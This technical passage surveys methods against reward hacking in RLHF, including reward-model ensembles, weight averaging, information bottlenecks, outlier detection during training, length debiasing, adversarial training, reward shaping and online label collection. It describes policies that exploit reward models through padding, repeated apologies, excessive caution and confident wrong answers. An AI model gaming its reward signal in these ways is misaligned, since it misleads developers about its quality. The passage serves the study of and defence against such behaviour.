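Keeping a policy close to its starting point helps little when the starting policy already produces responses that the reward model overrates. Developers can instead try to correct the reward model's scores by changing how they train reward models, combine them or use their output. Most of these methods require no extra human labels.

### Combining several reward models

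A developer can train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random settings, and combine their scores in an *ensemble*. The scores tend to be similar for responses like those in the training data and to differ where the data is sparse. Suppose three reward models score four replies to a tax question.

| Reply | True reward | The three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
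|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and familiar | 2.0 | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Excellent but unusual | 3.0 | 3.2, 3.0, 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Rambling | 0 | 5.0, 2.6, 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Confident but wrong | 0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If only the first three replies are available, averaging chooses the rambling one, because one very high score outweighs the others. Ranking replies by their lowest score, a rough form of pessimism, chooses the careful reply and rejects the excellent one, because a single low score is enough to rule a reply out. Penalising disagreement chooses the excellent reply here, but using the full variance as the penalty would choose the careful one.

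In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested all three rules against a gold model. With best-of-n, the two cautious rules nearly eliminated over-optimisation. With PPO, they reduced over-optimisation, and combining them with a small KL penalty prevented it.

No single rule works best for every language model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method, InfoRM, with the same three rules on four language models and four sets of test prompts, using GPT-4 to judge the answers. On all four sets, the lowest-score rule came closest to InfoRM for both Llama models, while averaging came closest for Mistral and Qwen.

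### When the whole ensemble is wrong

All three rules choose the confident but wrong reply if it is available, because the reward models agree on it. Averaging has the same limit. If each model's error has standard deviation σ, and any two models' errors have correlation c, the average of k scores has an error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{k}}$$

If each reward model's error has standard deviation σ and the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.45σ. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it is 0.77σ, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.71σ.

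*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensemble members share errors when they share pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better but still didn't eliminate reward hacking. This is compatible with the gains that Coste and colleagues measured, because disagreement between members exposes errors that vary from one training run to the next, many of which are caused by limited data, but not errors that occur in every run.

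Pretraining each member of an ensemble separately takes far more compute than repeating only the final stage of training, and it doesn't help with raters' systematic mistakes, because every member learns from the same labels. Every member also has to score every response.

### Averaging inside one model

WARM, a method that Ramé and colleagues published in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models into a single model. Scoring then takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. But the merged model gives only one score, so training can't penalise disagreement between the original models.

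Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM against other methods on 16 combinations of language model and test set. InfoRM's margin, measured as wins minus losses, was larger against WARM than against the best ensemble in all 16 combinations. In three of them, it was larger against WARM than even against an ordinary reward model. These results compare WARM with the ensembles only indirectly, because the two were never tested against each other.

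*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) averages several scores from one reward model. The model scores each response separately under six differently worded instructions to judge its quality. For each instruction, it calculates 12 scores, with random parts of its final layers switched off each time. The 12 passes add only about 7% to the scoring time, but using six instructions instead of one takes six times the computation.

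Most of the gain in accuracy came from an instruction describing the model's task. On one dataset, the instruction alone raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0%, and all the averaging then raised it only to 75.5%.

Xue also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO and a very weak KL penalty. The gold score rose and then fell with an ordinary reward model, but with PIRA it was still rising when training ended. But the gold model and the reward model both came from the Qwen2.5 family, so they could share weaknesses.

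### Making every feature cost something

An ordinary reward model can use any feature that helps it fit the training comparisons, including accidental ones. InfoRM discourages this with an *information bottleneck*. It first turns each response into a short list of numbers, s, drawn from a normal distribution that depends on the response, and then calculates the reward from that list. Its loss is

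$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(s_w)-\hat r(s_l)\big)+b\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid y_w)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s\mid y_l)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

where b sets the price of information. A number that has mean 0 and variance 1 for every response carries no information and costs nothing. Suppose one number instead has a mean of 2 for long responses and −2 for short ones, with a variance of 0.1. It now records length clearly, at a cost of 2.7 nats for each response. Training keeps it only if knowing the length improves the predictions enough to justify the price.

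The bottleneck removes clues that only weakly predict raters' choices, and these aren't always the misleading ones. If raters consistently prefer confident answers, confidence predicts their choices well, so the bottleneck keeps it. It could also discard important information that raters seldom check, such as whether a reply cites the right tax rule. Wang and colleagues regard this kind of compression as a cause of reward hacking, because a valid argument and an invented one can then receive the same score.

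Miao and colleagues trained policies with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a mixture of prompts testing helpfulness and harmlessness. With an ordinary reward model, the policies' win rates fell markedly late in training. With InfoRM, win rates didn't fall on helpfulness prompts, and answers were shorter, but win rates still fell somewhat on harmlessness prompts.

The table compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model whose policy also had a KL penalty. Each cell gives InfoRM's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The last column shows the results with an added penalty on unusual responses, explained below.

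| Policy | Helpfulness, InfoRM alone | Harmlessness, InfoRM alone | Harmlessness, with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.4% to 9.9% | 34.9% to 28.4% | 42.8% to 16.1% |
| Mistral | 70.5% to 9.1% | 37.6% to 32.9% | 45.2% to 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 62.1% to 14.7% | 29.7% to 37.8% | 33.9% to 27.1% |
| Llama 3 | 63.1% to 12.1% | 25.1% to 27.3% | 42.1% to 18.8% |

InfoRM was far better on helpfulness. On harmlessness, an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty did about as well as InfoRM, and did better with Qwen2.5.

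### Detecting exploitation during training

InfoRM's short lists of numbers can also help to detect exploitation. Miao and colleagues found that responses which GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far from the starting policy's responses in this space. Their detector works as follows:

1. Convert many of the starting policy's responses into lists, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
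2. For each response from the trained policy, calculate the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance relative to the normal spread of the data:

$$D^2=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

3. Flag the response if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should be that far away.
4. Track the share of responses flagged.

When each response is represented by a list of 64 numbers, the starting policy's responses have an average D² of 64, and the detector flags any response above about 93. In training with ordinary reward models, the flagged share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. A developer could use that rise to decide when to stop training.

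However, the detector measures how unusual a response is, not how bad it is. It could flag the excellent but unusual tax reply and miss a confident mistake that the starting policy already makes. GPT-4's labels covered excessive caution, irrelevant answers, and padding or repetition, so the results provide little evidence about subtler faults. The method also depends on the bottleneck, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal space didn't reliably match the responses GPT-4 had labelled.

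The penalty in the table subtracts a multiple of D from each response's score. Miao and colleagues prove that this amounts to pessimism if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and a few other assumptions hold. The penalty clearly helped on harmlessness but made little difference on helpfulness. With Llama 2, InfoRM with the penalty won 28% of helpfulness comparisons against InfoRM without it and lost 24%. The flagged share also fell, but that isn't independent evidence of less exploitation, because the penalty directly reduces the distance that the detector measures.

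### Separating length from quality

Developers can directly target a bias they know about. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output to train the policy.

Suppose a reward model gives a 100-token reply a score of 1.0 and a 300-token reply a score of 1.6. If length contributes 0.4 points per 100 tokens, subtracting that contribution leaves quality scores of 0.6 and 0.4, so the shorter reply now ranks higher. This is an improvement if the extra tokens are padding, but not if the question needed a long answer and the raters preferred the longer reply for its detail. The correct adjustment therefore depends on why raters chose the longer replies, which the labels don't record.

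Removing one known bias also leaves the others in place. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, as described earlier, their policy became more confident and less accurate.

### Training on responses that fool the reward model

Adversarial training can find faults that developers haven't thought of. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) train a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores high but another scores low. They then add these responses to the training data as rejected examples and train the reward model again.

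In the ensemble example, the search would find the rambling reply, which scores 5.0 with one model and 0.5 with another. Adding a training pair that prefers the careful reply to the rambling one would give the first model a large loss of about 2.95, so training would quickly lower the rambling reply's score. Bukharin and colleagues report that policies then train more stably.

This improves coverage where a policy would otherwise exploit the reward model, but the search requires its own reinforcement learning. The labels are also only guesses. The excellent but unusual reply scores 3.2 with one model and 1.3 with another, so the search might find it too and wrongly label it as bad. The search still can't find the confident but wrong reply, because the models agree on it.

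### Flattening high scores

Developers can also leave the reward model alone and change how much the policy gains from a very high score. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, replace the score with

$$u(x,y)=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

where y_ref is a response from the reference policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, u is the predicted chance that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference response.

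| Score above the reference response | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99995 |

Suppose a real improvement raises a score from 1 to 3, and an exploit raises it from 3 to 10. Under the original score, the improvement adds 2 points and the exploit adds 7. After shaping, the improvement adds 0.22 and the exploit adds less than 0.05. The limit on the shaped reward also rules out the extreme failure that heavy-tailed rewards can cause under a KL penalty.

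Fu and colleagues report that their method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge, was at least 5 percentage points higher than those of competing methods. The method still resisted reward hacking after two passes through the training data.

Shaping doesn't change the order of the scores, though, so it has no effect on best-of-n. It also does little about errors in scores of ordinary size. In Gans's example, the scores for A, B and C lie within 0.16 of each other, where the curve is almost straight. Shaping would shrink the gaps between them to about a quarter of their size, which has the same effect as quadrupling β, and C would still have the highest score. Shaping also reduces the reward for real improvements among very good responses. Raising a score from 3 to 4 adds only 0.03 to the shaped reward, and Razin and colleagues proved that low variance in rewards can make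 training slow.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

All the methods so far set the reward before the policy starts to change, which can cause problems. In an example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, so the policy apologised more and more. Its scores rose, and training collapsed.

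A method called R2M keeps adjusting the reward model without collecting new human judgements. It uses the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. To test whether these contain useful information, the researchers sorted responses by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. On a scale where 1 means identical, the hidden states had an average similarity of 0.75 within the normal group, 0.67 within the exploiting group, and 0.45 between the two groups.

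R2M repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The reward model combines its own representation of each response with the policy's hidden states, and produces a score.
3. The policy trains on the scores.
4. For each prompt, the reward model trains on a pair made up of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, with the highest labelled as preferred.

The weight on the hidden states starts at zero, grows during roughly the first 40% of training, and then stays at 30% or 40%, depending on the policy. Only the scoring layer and the part that reads the hidden states are updated, so the extra computation is small.

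The weakness is in step 4, which uses the reward model's own scores as labels. In the apology example, an apologetic response would probably have the highest score, so R2M would label it as preferred and reinforce the mistake. The hidden states may show that apologies differ from normal answers, but no label marks the apologies as worse. Huang and colleagues use the apology case to illustrate the problem but don't report testing R2M on it. Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its evaluator adapt to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

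R2M also has a second loss, meant to widen the gaps between scores when a group of responses has nearly equal scores. This loss first rescales each group's scores to the same spread, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same loss as scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. It therefore can't distinguish a real difference in quality from a tiny error, although Huang and colleagues argue that it amplifies only real differences. Their theorem about R2M shows only that an upper bound on the reward model's error is lower, not that the error itself is lower.

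Even so, the results were good. The table gives win rates with one reinforcement-learning algorithm, RLOO. The chat results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and are corrected for length. The summaries came from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward model | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further on labelled pairs before the run | 30.5% | 67.3% |
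| Scoring layer updated, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Full R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Adding hidden states without training the reward model to use them made results worse, and on chat it was about as bad as adding random noise. Updating only the scoring layer helped on chat but not on summaries. Combining the two changes worked best on both tasks, and R2M's chat answers were also about 8% shorter than those produced with the fixed reward model.

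GPT-4 judged the summaries, and the chat benchmark also uses an AI judge. Huang and colleagues report win rates only at the end of training, so the results don't show whether R2M delays or prevents a later decline. They also point to higher rewards during training, but the reward model's scoring changes during training, so higher rewards aren't evidence that the policy is improving.

### Do benchmark scores predict resistance?

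Public benchmarks measure a reward model's accuracy, which was a poor guide to the results of optimisation in Gans's example. InfoRM's results show a similar gap between accuracy and optimisation results with real models. With Qwen2.5, InfoRM was slightly less accurate than an ordinary reward model on held-out helpfulness comparisons (74.4% against 74.7%), but the policy trained with InfoRM won 71% of helpfulness comparisons and lost 13%.

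Benchmarks with less familiar questions did favour InfoRM, but by small margins. On RewardBench, it scored 78.5% with Qwen2.5, compared with 77.3% for the ordinary model. Comparisons between model families are even less reliable. InfoRM scored only 68.7% with Llama 2, but its policy's win rate on helpfulness prompts stayed steady, while the policy trained on the ordinary Qwen2.5 reward model got worse. The policies also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model, but it shows that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee safer training.

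RewardBench 2 (Malik et al., 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its questions require the reward model to pick one good response out of four. Malik et al. found that scores on it correlate well with best-of-n results. The scores predict PPO results less reliably, because a high-scoring reward model can still work badly if it comes from a different model family than the policy.

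This difference makes sense because a fixed benchmark can sample responses from the starting policy, but not the responses that reinforcement learning will later make common. A low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score doesn't remove the need to measure quality during training.

### The defences side by side

Models, not humans, judged all the policy results in the table. Coste and colleagues evaluated their ensembles only with a gold model, while the evidence for InfoRM, score flattening and R2M comes from AI judges. An AI judge doesn't necessarily share the reward model's errors, but it may favor the same confident or polished answers.

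| Method | Errors it can reduce | Extra cost | Main remaining failure | What judged the policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Errors that vary between training runs | Several reward models score every response | Errors that all members share | Gold model; GPT-4 |
| Weight averaging (WARM) | Similar to averaging an ensemble | Several training runs, but normal scoring cost | Shared errors; no measure of disagreement | GPT-4 |
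| Several instructions (PIRA) | Errors that depend on the wording of the task | Six times the scoring computation | Errors that appear under every wording | Gold model; GPT-4o |
| Information bottleneck (InfoRM) | Reliance on weak, accidental clues | Small changes to the reward model | Biases that predict raters' choices well | GPT-4 |
| Adversarial training | High scores that another reward model doubts | A separate search with reinforcement learning | Mistakes on which the models agree | Gold model; AI judges |
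| Score flattening | Incentives to seek extreme scores | Almost none | Wrong rankings stay wrong | AI judges |
| R2M | Errors that appear as the policy changes | Small updates in every round | Its own mistakes become training labels | AI judges |

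## Do new comparisons collected during training help?

R2M updates the reward model during training, but uses the reward model's own scores as labels. Developers can instead get independent labels by showing raters the current policy's responses, then refit the reward model to the raters' choices. PSPL does this in every round, and researchers who work on language models call it *online* or *iterated* RLHF. Training makes overrated responses more common, so the current policy's output includes many that the reward model gets wrong.

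### One round of new labels

In Gans's example, the reference policy writes the bad response C only 2% of the time, so only about 20 of every 1,000 comparisons between its responses are between A and C. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and the true qualities of 0.9 and 0.4 are the rewards, 20 comparisons measure the gap of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.5. C could come out ahead by chance. One round of online RLHF would then go as follows:

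1. Optimise the policy against the reward model. At β = 0.005, it writes C 69% of the time and A 31%.
2. Have this policy write two responses to each of 1,000 prompts.
3. Ask raters which response is better. About 430 of the pairs compare A with C.
4. Refit the reward model to the old and new comparisons. The standard error of the gap falls to about 0.1.
5. Return the policy to its starting point and optimise it against the new reward model.

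Collecting new labels too late makes them useless. If the policy always writes C, both responses in every pair are C, and raters cannot show that A is better. Pairing each new response with one from the reference policy avoids this, because 98% of the pairs then compare C with A or B.

The new reward model may overrate some other response, which the next policy would then produce often, so one round of new comparisons may not be enough.

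### From Atari to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected human comparisons and trained the reward model in parallel. They report that feedback collected during training improved performance and stopped agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. When the reward model learned only from early behaviour, some agents behaved oddly. In Pong, for example, an agent could learn to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies.

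Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to a chatbot in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), updating their models about once a week with new human comparisons. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) that the updates were meant to fix reward models that were unreliable for high-scoring responses, where data were scarce.

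### Four rounds against a gold model

Wolf and colleagues tested how over-optimisation changes from round to round. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million, and a gold model with 7 billion replaced the raters. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The KL penalty was very weak, so policies could move hundreds of nats from their starting point.

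In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL exceeded about 200 nats. In the fourth round, when each policy restarted from the supervised model, the score stayed positive even at high KL.

Some of this improvement could come from more labels. The best method pooled the comparisons from all four rounds, and Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces over-optimisation. But a version that trained each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons also avoided the collapse. Its last reward model had no more data than its first, so the improvement probably came from which responses the data contained. Pooling still gave higher gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

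Restarting the policy mattered too. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Long training had also made its outputs less varied, which left later rounds less room to improve it. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters worked better, but runs that had badly over-optimised still didn't recover.

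They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With 70-million-parameter models, this was no better than using the latest one. By the fourth round, taking the average or lowest score across 160-million-parameter models came close to the results of pooling the data.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after four. The experiments used small models, with a gold model as rater, so the number of useful rounds could differ for a large chatbot with human raters.

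### Good responses that the policy rarely writes

Online labels are good at correcting overrated responses because the policy generates those responses often, but they are much worse at finding underrated ones. For example, if each draft has a one-in-a-million chance of being the best reply to a tax question, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200,000 drafts used in 100,000 comparisons is that reply.

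Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can defeat online DPO, which repeatedly compares two of the current policy's responses and refits the policy. In their example with two possible responses, there is a fixed chance that every policy stays at least 1/8 short of the best penalised objective for

$$T\le\tfrac12\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{8\beta}\Big)$$

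rounds. This is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The reference policy writes the better response so rarely that raters may never see it.

Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy, and adds an *exploration bonus* to DPO's loss:

$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{XPO}}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\text{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}}^{(i)}+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)$$

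The second term makes the policy less likely to repeat the reference policy's responses, so other responses become more likely. RPO, which is pessimistic, has an extra term with the opposite sign. XPO is *optimistic*, meaning that it tries the policy that would be best if the uncertain rewards turned out to be high. The raters' choices then show whether those rewards are in fact high.

Two policies in Liu, Lu and colleagues' example have equal DPO losses, but XPO's bonus favours the one that nearly always gives c, the worst response. This is because that policy gives the reference policy's responses a lower average log-probability, −3.8 compared with −1.4 under the better policy. It would be a mistake to deploy the worse policy, but it is useful for collecting comparisons, because nearly every new pair would compare c with a response from the reference policy, usually a or b. Since c would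 lose most of these comparisons, DPO's loss would eventually outweigh the bonus. XPO keeps the policies from all rounds and returns the best one, which a developer can identify with validation data.

Leaving out constants and logarithms of T, the returned policy's shortfall after T comparisons is at most about

$$(V+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{T}}$$

Here R is the largest possible total reward, V limits the size of the implicit rewards, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. C_cov is coverability, now measured over whole trajectories. It is at most 2 in the two-response example, however rarely the reference policy writes the better response. The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimum, and that the loss is minimised exactly, which can be hard. It does not cover environments with random transitions,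 such as conversations with unpredictable users.

### The same bonus from a reward model

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, derive a similar bonus by changing how the reward model fits the comparisons:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r}\Big[\text{fitting loss}(r)-\alpha\max_{\pi}J_\beta(r,\pi)\Big]$$

J_β(r, π) is the usual KL-penalised objective for policy π under reward r. If two rewards fit the comparisons equally well, VPO picks the one that allows a higher J_β. Adding 100 to every score would raise J_β without changing the fit, so VPO fixes the average reward of a chosen *calibration policy* at 0. Substituting DPO's closed form for the reward turns the preference for higher J_β into a log-probability term like XPO's, computed on responses from the calibration policy. Reversing the sign of this term gives a pessimistic method for offline data.

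For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Cen and colleagues prove that cumulative regret grows roughly as √T. However, their bound contains a factor of e^(C/β), where C limits the size of the weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.02, that factor is about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound gives little information when β is small. XPO's guarantee does not contain this factor.

The table compares repeated DPO with each method after its last round. Models supplied all the new preference labels.

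| Benchmark | Repeated DPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| XPO: AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 27.33% | 29.35% |
| XPO: Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| VPO: AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 22.19% | 22.15% |
| VPO: MT-Bench, average score | 7.46 | 7.61 |

Xie and colleagues caution that retraining with a different random seed can change the chat results by 3 to 4 points, more than XPO's advantage. VPO led on AlpacaEval by 2 points after its first round, but the lead then disappeared. Cen and colleagues took the DPO figures from another paper instead of running the baseline themselves. Theory therefore supports these bonuses more strongly than the experiments do.

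### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a fixed number of labels can also choose which comparisons raters see. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes work that chooses informative prompts from work that encourages novel responses. A third option is to choose among pairs that the policy has already generated. Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions varied most, but this made performance worse in some tasks.

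Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, got much better results with a similar rule at Google DeepMind. Their policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, which form 120 pairs. One hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict the chance that one response in a pair beats the other, and the rater sees the pair for which these predictions have the highest variance.

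Suppose three such networks all predict 50% for one pair, but 10%, 50% and 90% for another. Both averages are 50%, but all three predictions for the first pair are the same, so labeling it would add little information. For one prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

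Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Online RLHF with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than the offline version with the same number of labels. This supports the idea that Wolf and colleagues' gains didn't come only from more data.

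New labels alone didn't make training stable. Earlier online methods improved at first and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to each response's training signal. Without the constant, the signal is the predicted chance that the response beats its alternative, minus one half.

They also project that a million online labels would match a billion offline ones, but this depends on extrapolating the offline curve from 200,000 labels to a billion. The measured tenfold reduction in labels is more credible, although the same simulated rater labelled the comparisons and graded the final policies, as in PSPL's image experiment. The paper deliberately omits some details needed to reproduce the results.

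Choosing pairs by disagreement gives low priority to comparisons that would reveal an error shared by all 100 networks, so it can miss the same errors an ensemble does. Choosing some pairs at random would give raters a chance to catch them.

### Slow labels and unreliable judges

With batches of 64, collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 batches. If 64 raters work at once and each comparison takes five minutes, the waits add up to about 26 hours. Larger batches mean fewer waits, but the labels then compare outputs from an older policy. Retraining also takes time. Even with Wolf and colleagues' small models and no human raters, each run of four rounds took about 35 hours on one graphics processor.

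Raters may also be unable to judge the new policy's responses, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and further rounds of comparisons won't correct mistakes that the raters share. Asghari and colleagues suggest having an AI system give a reason, for a person to check, for preferring one response, but they didn't test this.

Replacing people with a model judge removes most of the delay, but the reward model then learns from the new labels to agree with the judge, even about responses the judge overrates. The risk is greater when the judge and the policy are closely related. In a separate test on summaries, Cen and colleagues used a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and a larger one as the judge, but didn't measure how often the two shared errors. A developer could check for such errors by having people label a random sample of each round's outputs and comparing their choices with the judge's.
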